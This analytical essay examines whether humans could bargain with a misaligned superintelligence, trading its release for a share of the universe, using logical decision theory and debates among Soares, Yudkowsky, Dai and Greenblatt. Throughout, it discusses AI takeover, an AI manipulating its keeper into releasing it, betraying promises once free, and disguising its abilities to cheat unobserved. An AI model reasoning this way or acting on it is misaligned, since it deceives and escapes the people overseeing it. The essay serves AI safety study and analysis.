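Under FDT, an AI can have a use for r0 even when it is already free and knows that the humans let it out. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss this kind of case using a variant of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. The predictor puts in the million only if she expects the agent to leave the thousand behind on seeing both boxes full. CDT and EDT agents who see the million take both boxes. An FDT agent leaves the thousand, because it is choosing what its decision function returns when it sees two full boxes, and the predictor worked that out before she filled them. This is the same problem as whether to pay the driver after reaching the city. Soares therefore doesn't assume that the AI will ignore a debt once it is free. He thinks it would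 pay if its release had depended on its paying.

### Testing the premises

LDT agents look after their own goals because of how the theory ranks options. Avoiding this means changing what the AI wants or how it reasons. Some people suggested to Soares that training might leave an AI with real compassion, especially if it involved many agents in social situations. He considers that a false hope, but in any case it would be a change to the AI's values, and an AI that cared about humans would need no bargain.

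A reader of Soares's argument suggested that a thoroughly updateless AI might choose as if it did not yet know which agent it was. Such an AI might leave something for humans because, as far as it knew from that position, it could have had human values. This would not require humans to predict anything. The reader warned that the idea could be crazy and offered it only as the most plausible way for updateless decision theory to help. Another reader replied that an AI that already knows it wants paperclips has no incentive to start reasoning as if it didn't.

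The requirement that the human's choice depend on the AI's led to a dispute about the prisoner's dilemma. A reader argued that building a superintelligence is a poor match for the dilemma because humanity cannot make its move conditional on its opponent's. Dai replied that, by definition, players in a prisoner's dilemma cannot do that either. Dai credited Yudkowsky with the idea that they could still respond to each other through simulation or logical inference. The reader answered that players normally at least know who they are facing, and that nobody can coordinate with an opponent they know nothing about.

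Dai is right about the definition. An LDT agent facing its exact copy cannot see the copy's move either, and it still has a reason to cooperate. But a human and a superintelligence can be in a prisoner's dilemma with nothing linking their choices, and an LDT agent defects in that case, so Dai's point does not show that the bargain works. If Soares is right, humans can't make their choices depend on the AI's decision because they can't follow its reasoning. The rules of the game don't prevent it, since humans who could follow that reasoning would not need to see the AI's move.

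Yudkowsky had told Dai much the same in 2009. He argued that if a human is wrong about what such an agent would do, the agent can work out that the human is not really computing its decision, and that the human's move therefore does not depend on that decision. Dai still thinks Yudkowsky was too optimistic then about how well weaker players could predict stronger ones, and that this optimism helped create the hope Soares later attacked.

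Soares's claim that a human guess is not sensitive to the AI's choice is his most open to challenge, because it concerns what people can do rather than what a theory recommends. He argues that a modern AI is an enormous collection of numbers that nobody can interpret in detail, and that an AI that planned to betray people could say anything a trustworthy one would say in its own favour.

This makes sensitivity likely to be low, but does not make it zero. Much depends on what the AI holds fixed when it considers deciding differently. Soares holds its code fixed, so the keeper would have read the same code and could have responded to the decision only by reasoning correctly about what the code would do. On Kocurek's alternative reading, the AI instead supposes that it had been the kind of agent that pays. Its code would then have been different, and the keeper might have noticed some of the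 difference without understanding it. That could make r0 slightly smaller than r1, but probably not much smaller, since whatever settles a choice in the distant future may be far from the parts of the code that the keeper looked at, and the AI might arrange for that.

Noosphere89 (2022), in *Logical Decision Theories*, replied that humans might make their choices depend on the AI's decision by using methods that make it report what it internally believes. Noosphere89 put the chance that the first human-level AI would rapidly improve itself beyond human understanding at only 2–3%, so humans would have time to use such methods. But the post does not explain how these methods would create the dependence. At best, an honest report would reveal what the current AI expects to do, but its far more capable successor would make the choice. If progress is gradual, as Noosphere89 expects, the gap in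 capability between each AI and its successor would be smaller, but someone would have to check every step.

Even one very perceptive person might not be enough. Suppose a keeper can read the AI perfectly, but there is a 90% chance that management will overrule the keeper and release the AI to beat a competitor. An AI that would hand over the agreed share always gets out, and one that would betray the keeper gets out nine times in ten. Keeping the agreement raises the AI's chance of release by only 10 percentage points, so the limit on the share is 10%, even though the keeper never makes a mistake. The AI responds to the whole process that decides on its release, including the people who ignore the keeper's judgment.

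If r1 and r0 are equal, the AI loses nothing from the humans by betraying them, but others might still punish it. Aliens who could see how the AI had treated its makers might refuse to trade with it. Soares doubts that they would, and he adds that everything they had to offer would have to be worth more to the paperclipper than the half of the universe it kept by cheating. One reader thought he was too sure of this, because nobody knows how much aliens might have that a typical misaligned AI would want. Even if the aliens did deter the AI, humans would get their share because of the aliens' response, not because of their own prediction.

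### What would still be left to negotiate

Soares also lists difficulties that would remain even if humans could tell whether an AI would give them a share in return for its release. Humans would also need to know how large the share would be, and to release the AI less readily for a smaller one. If they could tell only that the AI would give them something, it would give them the smallest share that qualified.

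Another AI could also outbid them. Soares warns that if a rival team is close behind with a similar design, the confined AI might do better by striking a deal with the rival's AI. In one reader's example, an AI that wants paperclips faces humans who demand half the universe. It lets them keep it locked up, and the next AI, which wants staples, gets out and turns three quarters of the universe into paperclips in return. To include this in the toy calculation, let o be the share the AI can expect if it stays confined. The limit becomes

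(1 − r0/r1)(1 − o)

If o is 75%, humans who could read the AI perfectly could get at most 25% of the universe, and humans with release probabilities of 0.50 and 0.45 could get at most 2.5%.

The humans would also have to specify what the AI must give them in return. Soares imagines humans who want half the universe turned into diamonds and who explain that they mean carbon atoms bonded in a tetrahedral pattern. The AI does not think in English, so they would have to find the matching concept in its mind and confirm that its commitment refers to that concept and not to a similar one. What humans actually want is much harder to specify than diamonds. Several readers objected that a superintelligence would know what people meant, or could commit to finding out later. That is probably true, but the humans would still have to check that the AI has committed to the right thing.

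Finally, Soares argues that anyone who could do all this would not need the bargain. They could keep an AI suspended on disk unless it produced the code for a new AI that they could verify and that would devote 0.1% of the universe to paperclips and the rest to what humanity would want on reflection. If it refused, they could try another AI.

A reader replied that the other AIs might refuse as well. The situation resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. If every AI that the humans might create would turn down less than half, each can expect more than if they all accepted 0.1%, and humans with a competitor close behind can't keep trying forever. So reading the AI perfectly would raise the upper limit on what humans could get, but wouldn't guarantee that they got close to it.

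### The argument as a point about promises

Soares and Yudkowsky returned to the argument in the online supplement to their 2025 book, where they ask whether a young AI that promised to share the universe would keep its promise once it became a superintelligence. They expect it to break the promise because it would have neither a sense of honour nor a practical reason to keep it.

*If Anyone Builds It* offers an evolutionary explanation of why people sometimes keep promises that no longer benefit them. A good reputation pays off only in the distant future, and natural selection had trouble producing genes for being honest only when reputation matters. A general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve. Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that AI training would arrive at the same shortcut. They add that even human honour often fails when one side becomes much stronger, as when European powers broke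 treaties with Native Americans who could no longer resist them. Bargaining theory raises a similar problem, which Mohseni (2026) applies to humans and AI in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*. A party whose power is growing cannot credibly promise to keep today's terms.

The practical reason is the same as in the 2022 argument. The superintelligence could look back and conclude that the humans "would've released any old AI", and so had given it no reason to help them. Even if the young AI can bind itself, the humans can't tell whether it has. The young AI may also be sincere but wrong about its successor, much as few adults feel bound by promises they made at four. Giving the humans tools for reading its mind wouldn't solve the problem either, because they couldn't check that the tools worked.

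Soares and Yudkowsky think a realistic AI would more likely resemble the used-car dealer who is honest only with mechanics than an AI that always keeps or always breaks its promises. The supplement makes clearer than the 2022 version that if humans understood such an AI better, it would have a reason to become trustworthy, and they could also pick out the AIs that already are. Soares and Yudkowsky think two superintelligences could hold each other to bargains in this way, based partly on formal work with programs that read each other's code.

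They conclude that a superintelligence would not give up resources to keep a promise to humans "even in small quantities". This goes further than the keeper example, in which the keeper wanted half the universe and so needed r1 to be at least twice r0. For a payment of one part in a million, r0 only has to be lower than r1 by slightly more than a millionth of r1. One critic of the 2022 argument accepts it for large shares but still thinks a misaligned AI is somewhat likely to spend a tiny fraction of its resources on humans.

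## How much sensitivity a very small payment would need

Humans who release an AI on a guess can't expect half the universe, but they might still hope for a very small share. The share is at most 1 − r0/r1, where r0 is their chance of releasing an AI that would betray them and r1 is their chance of releasing one that would give them the share. If they ask for very little, r0 only needs to be very slightly lower than r1. Hardly anyone's judgement is completely useless, so a superintelligence might seem to have a reason to give them something.

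Soares's example of a small payment is one star system, which he estimates is about 10^-24 of the resources the AI could ever reach. The table's third column shows how many planned betrayals the humans would have to catch, out of those they would otherwise have let through. The last column expresses the same odds as a run of correctly called coin tosses.

| Payment | Share | Betrayals the humans must catch | Coin tosses called correctly in a row |
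|---|---|---|---|
| Half the universe | 0.5 | more than 1 in 2 | 1 |
| One part in a million | 10^-6 | more than 1 in a million | 20 |
| One part in a trillion | 10^-12 | more than 1 in a trillion | 40 |
| One star system | 10^-24 | more than 1 in a trillion trillion | 80 |

This reply assumes that any slight difference between r1 and r0 favours the humans, but it might not. Soares thinks an AI has an even stronger incentive to look trustworthy than to be trustworthy. If planning a betrayal made an AI slightly more charming, r0 would be higher than r1 and the AI would have no reason to pay anything. At a sensitivity of one part in 10^24, almost any influence is strong enough to matter, including those that raise r0 above r1.

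### A millionth to a trillionth

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, accepts Soares's 2022 argument for large shares of the AI's resources but not for small ones. By small he means between a millionth and a trillionth. He complains that Soares shifts to arguing about half the universe and nearly concedes the point when he returns to small amounts.

Greenblatt's range matters because keeping humans alive would take only a tiny share of an AI's resources. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* estimates that keeping them alive would probably delay an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very likely less than a year. The delay would forfeit well under a billionth of the resources that AIs could eventually reach. Keeping people only as uploads, digital copies of their minds, might take about a trillionth.

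By Soares's figure, even a trillionth is a trillion star systems, or about ten galaxies the size of the Milky Way. An AI could easily spare one star system millions of years from now, but somebody, or at least a scan of them, would have to survive until then to receive it. If the aim is to keep people who are now alive from dying, the payment could be as large as a billionth, and the humans would need the sensitivity of someone who can call 30 coin tosses in a row rather than 80.

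### Seventy-five coin tosses

To answer the objection about small payments, Soares imagines a critic asking whether an AI could put the chance that its keeper wasn't guessing below 10^-24. He thinks it could, because that is "only, what, 75ish independent coin tosses worth of evidence". (The exact figure is just under 80.) Each toss stands for a piece of evidence that is twice as likely if the keeper was guessing as if the keeper could tell. A superintelligence willing to use about a star's worth of resources to study humans could plausibly collect that much. Soares thinks people balk at such tiny probabilities because they are used to human limits.

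The AI could check which parts of its code the keeper looked at, scan the keeper's brain, or set a test in advance. In one of Soares's examples, an AI hides the password "potato" in a part of its mind that humans find too murky to understand. Another superintelligence would find the password and could repeat it to gain the AI's cooperation. A keeper who approves the AI without noticing the password shows that they didn't understand what they approved.

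Soares admits that a human might have a better than 10^-24 chance of making the release truly depend on the AI's decision. According to the table, that should be enough for a star system. But he adds that success would leave traces, and that if the human failed, which is far more likely, the AI could see the mistake.

### Paying only the humans who could tell

The traces matter because they let the AI treat successful and unsuccessful keepers differently. A toy calculation, again not Soares's own, shows how this affects the payment. Suppose one in ten possible keepers is a reader, who releases the AI only if it would pay that keeper. The other nine are guessers, who release it half the time regardless of what it would do. The payment is 10% of the universe, and the AI values all resources equally. The table shows the share of the universe the AI can expect under each policy.

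| The AI's policy | From readers | From guessers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay nobody | 0 | 45% | 45% |
| Pay everybody | 9% | 40.5% | 49.5% |
| Pay readers only | 9% | 45% | 54% |

Taken together, these keepers are sensitive enough to earn the payment. They release a paying AI 55% of the time and a traitor 45% of the time, so the limit on the share is about 18%. The AI does better by paying everybody than by paying nobody, but it does better still by paying only the readers. Paying the guessers always costs the AI something and never makes them more likely to release it, whatever the numbers are.

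So the limit applies separately to each group of keepers that the AI can distinguish from the others. The AI would pay almost any amount when dealing with readers, because their r0 is zero, but nothing when dealing with guessers, because their r0 equals r1. A human therefore benefits from the chance of being a reader only if they turn out to be one.

Newcomb's problem works the same way. Suppose the predictor reasons correctly about the agent two times in a thousand and otherwise predicts by tossing a coin. With the standard prizes, an agent that knows only this should take one box, but an agent that can see the predictor tossed a coin this time should take both.

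This also makes things worse for the perceptive keeper whose managers overrule them nine times out of ten. The 10% limit in that case depended on the AI being unable to tell the two kinds of release apart. If it can see that the managers would have released it regardless, it has no reason to pay.

### When the traces are not good enough

The AI might not be able to sort keepers perfectly. A reader could look like a guesser because somebody lost the records or because the crucial insight never got written down. To win over readers of this kind, the AI would have to pay every guesser who left the same traces. Let α be the chance that a keeper is a reader, e the chance that a reader looks like a guesser, and g the chance that a guesser releases the AI. When readers are rare, paying everybody who looks like a guesser is worthwhile if the share is below roughly

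α × e / g

Suppose one keeper in a billion is a reader and guessers release the AI half the time. The AI can refuse to pay a trillionth of the universe as long as fewer than one reader in 2,000 looks like a guesser, which takes about 11 coin tosses' worth of evidence. Refusing to pay a star system takes about 51 coin tosses' worth. So Soares's reply is weakest for a star system, the payment he discusses, and strongest for the larger payments in Greenblatt's range.

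The tosses also have to be independent. If there is one chance in a trillion that somebody doctored all the records to make a reader look like a guesser, checking more of those records can't bring e below a trillionth. With the numbers above, the AI should then hand over the star system. It could lower e further by using separate kinds of evidence, such as a brain scan as well as the password test.

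Collecting the evidence also takes resources. An AI would not use up a star system's worth of resources to avoid giving one away, unless it wanted to study humans for other reasons. Checking logs and scans presumably takes much less than that, but if the payment were only the size of an asteroid, the AI could justify using fewer resources to investigate.

In the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, Greenblatt points out that sparing humans requires the AI to give up the most during the takeover and just after it, when it may not yet be very good at predicting others. He raises this as a difficulty for trade in general, but it also means that the AI may have to decide before it has 80 tosses' worth of evidence about anyone. This is of limited help to humans, because sparing them at that stage could mean giving up close to a billionth, and the AI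 would then need far less evidence to justify refusing. It could also scan people's brains, kill them, and decide about payment later.

Readers could also protect the guessers by refusing to release any AI that would exploit one. In the table, paying only readers would then bring the AI 45% instead of 54%, and paying everybody would become its best policy. These readers would be like the onlookers who punish an LDT agent for exploiting a cooperate-rock. Soares doubts that many minds are like that, but a tiny payment wouldn't require many. With one such reader in a billion, the AI's best policy would be to pay everybody, as long as the share was no more than about two billionths.

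This works only if the AI gives weight to keepers who might have existed, even after it has seen that its actual keeper was a guesser. An updateless agent would do this, but it would also have to consider every other equally unlikely reader, including those who would insist on something else. It is hard to see why it should favor the readers who want guessers paid.

### Committing before looking

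An AI might also commit itself before examining the evidence. It could still commit to paying only the keepers who turn out to be readers, but it would have a reason to promise payment to everybody if humans could recognise that simple promise and not the selective one. When the payment is tiny, being selective saves the AI so little that even a very small advantage in being recognised would outweigh the saving. Humans would still have to tell whether the promise would bind the superintelligence that the AI later became.

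Soares and Greenblatt disagreed about a similar case in the comments on *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. Greenblatt suggested that civilisations that don't yet know whether they can handle AI would all want to insure one another against a takeover before finding out. Soares compared this to asking healthy people to share cancer insurance with a lifelong smoker who already has a tumour the size of a grapefruit. Greenblatt replied that the situation was like counterfactual mugging, the coin-toss case in which an updateless agent hands over $100 on tails. He thought the agent should also pay if the predictor replaced the coin with a digit of pi that anybody could look up.

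Soares answered that LDT is not about honouring commitments made in ignorance. He would pay the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker problem because, when he stands at the cash machine and imagines not paying, he imagines dying in the desert. Greenblatt agreed with this account and said he talks about commitments because they are easier to follow. By the same reasoning, an AI that imagines betraying a guesser imagines getting out anyway, whatever it used to believe about the guesser's abilities.

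### Goals that saturate

So far the AI has valued every star system equally. More generally, the humans' sensitivity has to exceed the fraction of total value that the AI loses by paying, which can be much smaller than the fraction of its resources that it gives up. Suppose that each extra star is worth steadily less to the AI, falling to nothing as it approaches owning everything. If it gives up a share s of the universe, it then loses only s² of what it values. This AI would lose as little by giving up a trillionth of the universe as a paperclipper would by giving up a star system. If it gave up only a star system, it would lose 10^-48 of what it values, and it would need about 160 tosses' worth of evidence to justify refusing.

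*You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* suggests that an AI might want only to survive, protect its reward signal, or finish a large but limited task. Such an AI would have little use for one more planet, so humans could bargain with it more easily. Soares agrees that a star is easier to get than a galaxy, and an asteroid easier than a star. He still expects humans to get nothing, though he thinks they might get a few kilograms of matter optimised for computing if he has made a mistake somewhere.

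One reason for doubt is that an AI could use up everything in pursuit of a goal that sounds limited. Soares expects that an AI concerned only with keeping its reward at the maximum would devote the whole universe to keeping it there for as long as possible. Even an AI with resources to spare could use them on many long shots other than the chance that a human keeper was sensitive, and other parties may be offering better deals.

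Saturation reduces how much the AI loses by paying, but it doesn't make the keeper's choice depend on the AI's decision. If the AI is certain that the keeper was guessing, it gains nothing by paying, even if losing the star system would barely matter to it.

Redwood Research's *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* proposes meeting preferences that take few resources to satisfy much earlier, while AIs are still working for their developers. An AI partly motivated by reward could then stop worrying about how to get more of it and concentrate on real safety problems, if it is inclined to. The developers would be giving the AI something while they were still in charge, so they wouldn't have to predict a superintelligence to earn a payment.

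### Kindness and outside buyers

Greenblatt could accept everything Soares says about traces and still expect a small payment. Redwood Research suggests that an AI might be slightly motivated to keep humans alive, either because it cares about them a little or because somebody else might compensate it. Both reasons could apply even if the keeper was only guessing. Soares explains why an AI wouldn't pay for a prediction that nobody made, but he needs further arguments to rule out payment for other reasons.

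Soares grants that humans would have a decent chance of an enjoyable future if an AI were kind enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on giving existing weak beings what they want, in the right way. But he doubts that training would produce exactly that preference. He thinks a faint interest in humans would probably be distorted, and the people now alive would probably not be the best way to satisfy it.

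Another critic told Greenblatt that caring slightly about something doesn't mean spending a little on it. Somebody who values peaches at $5 and apples at 5 cents just buys peaches, rather than devoting 1% of the pantry to apples. If sparing the Earth means giving up a galaxy, an AI that slightly prefers living humans may prefer the galaxy much more. Greenblatt replied that he means the kind of caring that sets aside a small fraction of one's resources, however large they turn out to be. He agrees that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter wouldn't care in this way.

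Redwood Research puts the chance that an AI has at least a small motive to keep humans alive at perhaps 85%, and the chance that this motive exists and is enough to protect people from industrial expansion at around 70%. The motive could fail if the AI is so impatient that a month's delay would lose it more than a millionth of what it values, or if several AIs are competing and can't coordinate. The AI might also never act on the motive, just as human organisations rarely act on their smallest priorities. And a small motive probably wouldn't stop an AI from killing people to make its takeover more likely to succeed. Overall, Redwood estimates that a takeover would kill about half of the people alive, with a 25% chance of extinction. One reader of these estimates put the chance that an AI would care even a little, for any reason, at no more than 10–15%.

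Outside buyers might include aliens that the AI meets as it expands, or civilisations elsewhere that succeeded at alignment and reward AIs for sparing their makers. Soares thinks an AI might store scans of human brains in case aliens want to buy them, and that aliens who are kind might give the scanned people somewhere to live. He insists that this would not be a trade between humans and the AI, because the humans would have lost everything and would be relying on the aliens' compassion. Greenblatt agrees that kindness is more likely to save humans than trade or insurance, though his wild guess is a 35% chance that such deals would matter. The buyers would have to judge what the AI would do in return for their payment, but it would make no difference to them whether the human keeper had been able to judge the AI's behaviour.

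## Predicting a policy without simulating the agent

Soares's keeper fails because they can't follow the AI's reasoning all the way to its decision. But a keeper who can't simulate a superintelligence might still make a coarse prediction, using a few general features of the agent to work out what any sensible agent would do in its place. Dai and Yudkowsky argued in 2009 about whether such predictions are good enough, starting from a puzzle about why cleverness can make an agent worse off.

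### Smart losers

Dai posted the puzzle to a mailing list in 2003 and called it "smart losers". He wondered why people aren't much cleverer than they are, and suggested it might be partly because clever people are harder to trust.

In the puzzle, many players meet in random pairs each round and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 2, and if both defect, each gets 0. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player loses 10. Everyone can see the results afterwards. All players start with a good reputation and lose it if they defect against someone who has one. Players cooperate with those who have a good reputation and defect against the rest.

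Dai then hides half of the results at random. A player who cheats a partner gains 1 immediately but has a 50% chance of being exposed and losing 2 in every later round. Honesty is still better if each round matters to the players at least half as much as the one before it.

But suppose a computer chooses the hidden rounds with a formula, a few clever players have worked it out, and everybody knows who they are. A clever player does best to cheat whenever nobody will see the result. An ordinary player who cooperates with a clever one therefore gets 2 half the time and loses 10 the other half, an average of −4. Ordinary players would do better to treat every clever player as a cheat from the start. If they all do that, they still get 2 from one another, while the clever players get nothing from them. With these payoffs, an ordinary player has reason to do this even if the others don't, unless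 each round matters more than about 85% as much as the one before.

### The calculation in the weaker player's head

When Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009, Yudkowsky told him in the comments to retract the old puzzle, because smart agents win. He argued that ordinary players can't predict which rounds are hidden, but they can predict a policy of cheating in hidden rounds. Clever players know this, so they adopt a policy of cooperating in those rounds too, and everyone trusts them. He allowed that clever players might still lose if ordinary players were too weak to simulate them, wrongly expected them to cheat, and always knew which players were clever.

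Dai answered that weak players have nearly always been like that. If they can't simulate the strong, their choices don't depend on what the strong decide, and the strong should cheat. The weak wouldn't need game theory to become suspicious, because they would learn from the first few clever players who cheated them. Another commenter pointed out that clever players who never cheated would earn a good reputation in the same way. Dai replied that evolution would not preserve this honesty, since a mutant who cheated in hidden rounds would do better than the rest.

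Learning from a track record works by ordinary cause and effect and needs no decision theory. Humans could learn some things about AIs this way, but a superintelligence decides only once whether to share the universe, and by then it's too late to learn from the result.

Yudkowsky agreed that evolution doesn't produce the agents he had in mind, because animals don't simulate one another. But he thought Dai was simulating a clever player. To conclude that such players should cheat in hidden rounds, Dai had to run "a very small and simple computation" in his own head. The player he modelled followed CDT and so ignored the fact that Dai was modelling it. An LDT agent would take into account both Dai's model and how Dai would act on it. Yudkowsky therefore thought that Dai could already predict such agents and had only put the wrong decision theory into his model.

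The same dispute came up elsewhere in the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, about AIs from different planets that meet in space and can't verify each other's code. Dai expected them to defect because he saw no link between their decisions. Yudkowsky replied that Dai was "guessing their source code" whenever he argued that they would defect, and that guessing it doesn't require examining the code in detail. He argued that if Dai heard that the first three such meetings had ended in cooperation, Dai would expect the fourth to end the same way. Nothing physical connects the four meetings, so Yudkowsky thought the connection had to be logical, as when people in two distant galaxies factorise the same number.

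This shows that people form expectations about minds they have never examined, and that some evidence would change those expectations. But a general expectation can be right about nearly every agent and still be wrong about the one that matters. Dai imagined a builder who secretly disagrees with Yudkowsky, makes an AI that defects, and has the AI erase the last trace of the plan from the builder's memory. Every other AI expects this one to cooperate, and it exploits them all. Yudkowsky accepted that this could work if such builders were rare and unpredictable. If they became common, LDT agents would start defecting even against one another.

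He also added the condition that the AI should cooperate only if the other side's cooperation depended on its own. He didn't want to build an AI that cooperated with strangers out of something like a human sense of honour, because an LDT agent would defect against it. A human who trusts a superintelligence because trusting seems decent, or because clever agents are supposed to be cooperative, doesn't meet that condition.

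### What Yudkowsky meant by a weaker player

Dai brought up the old thread about fifteen years later, in the comments on Soares's argument. He said Yudkowsky's 2009 position implied that humans could coordinate with an LDT agent in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, provided they didn't mistakenly expect it to defect. For AI, this would mean that if alignment is impossible, humans should "cooperate" by building an unaligned superintelligence, which should "cooperate" by treating them well. Dai had argued against the position at the time.

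Yudkowsky doubted that he had ever called advanced LDT agents friendly. He thought he would have said only that they coordinate well with each other and less well with humans. He had used "dumb player" to mean one who couldn't compute the formula for the hidden rounds but could otherwise simulate the other players faithfully, and hadn't realised that the discussion was about humans.

Dai wasn't persuaded. He pointed out that the puzzle's first paragraph mentions humans, and that Yudkowsky's remark about a small computation described what was happening in Dai's own mind.

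Dai seems to be right about the wording. But in the same 2009 comment, Yudkowsky warned about humans who get the computation wrong, so his position then implies only that humans could coordinate with such an agent if they got it right. He wrote as if Dai could simply correct such a mistake. The player Yudkowsky described later is much stronger than a human facing a superintelligence, because that player can work out everything except one list of numbers.

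One commenter had argued that humanity can't make its move conditional on the AI's. The same commenter guessed that Yudkowsky would expect an AI to be keen to trade with people who could reliably predict whether AIs would reward them, and who could build AIs that they predicted would do so. But learning to do that might be harder than aligning an AI in the first place. Dai eventually called the exchange a historical footnote.

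The footnote contains some evidence about how well people make these predictions. Dai and Yudkowsky both helped to invent this family of decision theories, but they reached opposite conclusions about what an ideal agent would do in the same puzzle, so at least one of them wasn't following any ideal agent's reasoning. Dai has since said his best guess is that there is very little logical correlation even between humans, so LDT gives humans much the same advice as CDT. Humans have similar brains and educations, so a human's reasoning would presumably correlate even less with a superintelligence's, unless the AI deliberately reasoned in a way that people could follow.

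### Knowing the result but not the moves

Yudkowsky uses the term "Vingean uncertainty", after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, for what people can and can't predict about a smarter agent. A spectator who could predict a chess champion's every move could play as well as the champion. Hardly any spectators can do that, but they can still be confident that the champion will beat an amateur, and the stronger the champion is, the more confident they can be. They can predict the result without predicting the moves because they know the champion's goal and how good the champion is at achieving it.

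Humans can confidently predict that a paperclipper will produce a large number of paperclips. Paying humans would be one possible step toward that result. As the AI gets more capable, humans can be more certain that it will produce the paperclips but less certain how, and the AI is more likely to have found a way that doesn't involve paying anyone.

Soares imagines a critic who suggests that if an AI would get more paperclips by trading with humans, something so intelligent would find a clever way to complete the trade. Soares replies that it would instead find a clever way to manipulate its keeper into letting it out. Both expect the AI to get what it wants, but the critic has only guessed which move it will choose.

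The chess forecast also shows that a prediction can be reliable without depending on the agent's decision. If the champion had privately decided to throw the game, the spectators would still have predicted a win.

General knowledge about an agent is sometimes enough to predict a particular choice. A commenter in another discussion of acausal trade gave the example of AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing program. Anyone who knows how it was trained can be sure that it would never take a bribe to lose, even if it understood bribes, because its only goal is to win the game it is playing. The commenter concluded that people can know what an agent will do if they know its goals and know that its design is robust, and that keeping its promises can be one of those goals. Another commenter replied that agents could have this goal but needn't, and that there were no examples yet of robustly designed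 agents with known goals.

AlphaZero's refusal is easy to predict because it follows directly from its goal, and nothing it might learn would make losing attractive. An AI that valued promise-keeping for its own sake would be similarly predictable. It would pay because of its values, and humans would have solved a large part of the alignment problem by giving it those values. A paperclipper pays only to get more paperclips, so anything it learns about other ways to get them could change its decision.

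### When a short argument follows the agent's policy

Suppose the keeper reasons that the AI wants paperclips, that it gets out only if someone correctly expects it to pay, and that it will therefore pay. This conclusion depends on the AI's decision only if the AI decides by the same argument, or by a longer one that always gives the same answer. One can check this by asking whether each fact that would change the AI's decision would also have changed the keeper's conclusion.

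In a toy version of Dai's game, which extends his payoffs, a short argument passes this test. Suppose the clever players choose one policy for the hidden rounds, and the ordinary players predict that policy and respond to it. If the clever players cheat, ordinary players would lose 4 on average by cooperating, so they refuse and the clever players get 0. If the clever players never cheat, everyone gets 2. The clever players therefore never cheat, and an ordinary player can work this out without knowing the formula.

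If a victim loses only 0.5 instead of 10, cooperating with a player who cheats in the hidden rounds brings an average of 0.75. Refusing brings 0, so ordinary players cooperate despite the cheating. The clever players average 2.5 by cheating and 2 by being honest, so they cheat.

| Victim's loss | Ordinary player's average from cooperating with a cheat | Ordinary player's response to cheating | Clever player's average from cheating | Clever player's average from honesty | Clever player's policy |
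|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −4 | refuse | 0 | 2 | honesty |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | cooperate anyway | 2.5 | 2 | cheating |

The change in payoffs that reverses the clever player's decision also reverses the ordinary player's prediction. The clever player's extra knowledge is only a list of hidden rounds, which has no bearing on which policy is better, so the ordinary player has solved a simplified version of the problem that leaves out nothing important.

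This no longer works if players can also hide that they are clever. Commenters on *Towards a New Decision Theory* noticed that players in Dai's puzzle suffer only if others know they are clever, so a clever player should pretend to be ordinary and cheat when nobody can see. Dai thought this disguise would not have been worth it for our ancestors, because they lived in gossiping tribes and would have had to act stupid almost all the time. Another commenter thought it would still have been worth it.

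With the victim's loss back at 10, a disguised player who cheats in every hidden round averages 2.5 minus the cost of the disguise. Honesty brings 2, so the disguise is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.5 per round. An ordinary player who has never thought of disguises does the same sum as before and concludes that clever players are honest. The ordinary player would reach this conclusion whether a disguise cost 0.4 or 0.6, so it doesn't depend on the clever player's decision, which changes at 0.5. The conclusion looks right even when it is wrong, because the players known to be clever don't cheat.

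A keeper who reasons about a superintelligence will probably overlook some of its options. The AI might persuade somebody else to let it out or, in an example from Soares, keep the letter of the agreement by making its paperclips vaguely human-shaped. The keeper can add these two possibilities to the argument, but a superintelligence is dangerous largely because it can think of options that humans can't.

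### What a short argument could earn

Let m be the probability that the keeper's argument leaves out nothing that would change the AI's decision. If the argument is complete, the keeper releases the AI only if it would pay. If the argument is incomplete, the keeper releases the AI whether or not it would pay. The keeper therefore always releases an AI that would pay, and releases one that would betray the keeper with probability 1 − m. By the earlier formula, the keeper could ask for a share of at most m. If m is one in a thousand, it seems the keeper could ask for a thousandth of the universe.

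But the AI knows what its decision depends on, so it can tell a complete argument from an incomplete one, and it would give the keeper a share only for a complete one. The keeper's expected share is therefore m times the agreed share, and the AI won't give a small share merely because m is greater than zero.

Asking for less could still help by raising m. An overlooked option affects the AI's decision only if it saves the AI more resources than it uses up. A deception that used up a star system's worth of resources would be pointless if the AI only had to hand over a single asteroid. Asking for less doesn't help if the keeper would have released the AI on the same argument anyway, because the AI then loses nothing by keeping everything.

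The AI could also make itself predictable by using only the short argument, since an agent has some control over how simple its decision procedure is. A predictable AI might get out when others don't. But the keeper reaches the same conclusion about an AI that stops at the short argument and one that keeps looking for something better. Stopping therefore helps the AI only if the keeper can see that it has stopped, which again requires the keeper to inspect the AI's reasoning.

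Even a correct argument that smart agents cooperate wouldn't settle how much the humans should get. A commenter on *Towards a New Decision Theory* asked how two AIs with identical copies of Yudkowsky's theory would play a lopsided game in which one counted human lives and the other paperclips. Another commenter noted that even in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation is only one of many efficient outcomes, and didn't know how the players would choose among them. For example, with Dai's payoffs, one player could always cooperate while the other defected a tenth of the time. The first would average 0.8 and the second 2.1, and both would do better than if they had both defected. Someone who knows only that smart agents reach efficient agreements can't tell whether humans would get 2.1, 0.8, or something much closer to zero.

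### Norms in place of simulations

In 2023 Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI safety, argued that simulation is the wrong way to think about cooperation between parties who can't communicate. If two civilisations simulate each other, the simulations nest without end. They can avoid this by each writing a finite argument about the other. Critch suggests that they would use such arguments to agree on norms for everybody, which he calls acausal normalcy, instead of negotiating one trade at a time.

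Critch relies on a short theorem called Payor's lemma. Let x be the statement that everyone keeps a certain norm. Suppose that everyone is disposed to keep the norm if they can prove that a proof of x would make x true. In other words, if "if x is provable, then x" is provable, then x is true. It follows that everyone keeps the norm:

1. If x is true, then "if x is provable, then x" is also true.
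2. Step 1 is itself provable, so if x is provable, "if x is provable, then x" is provable too.
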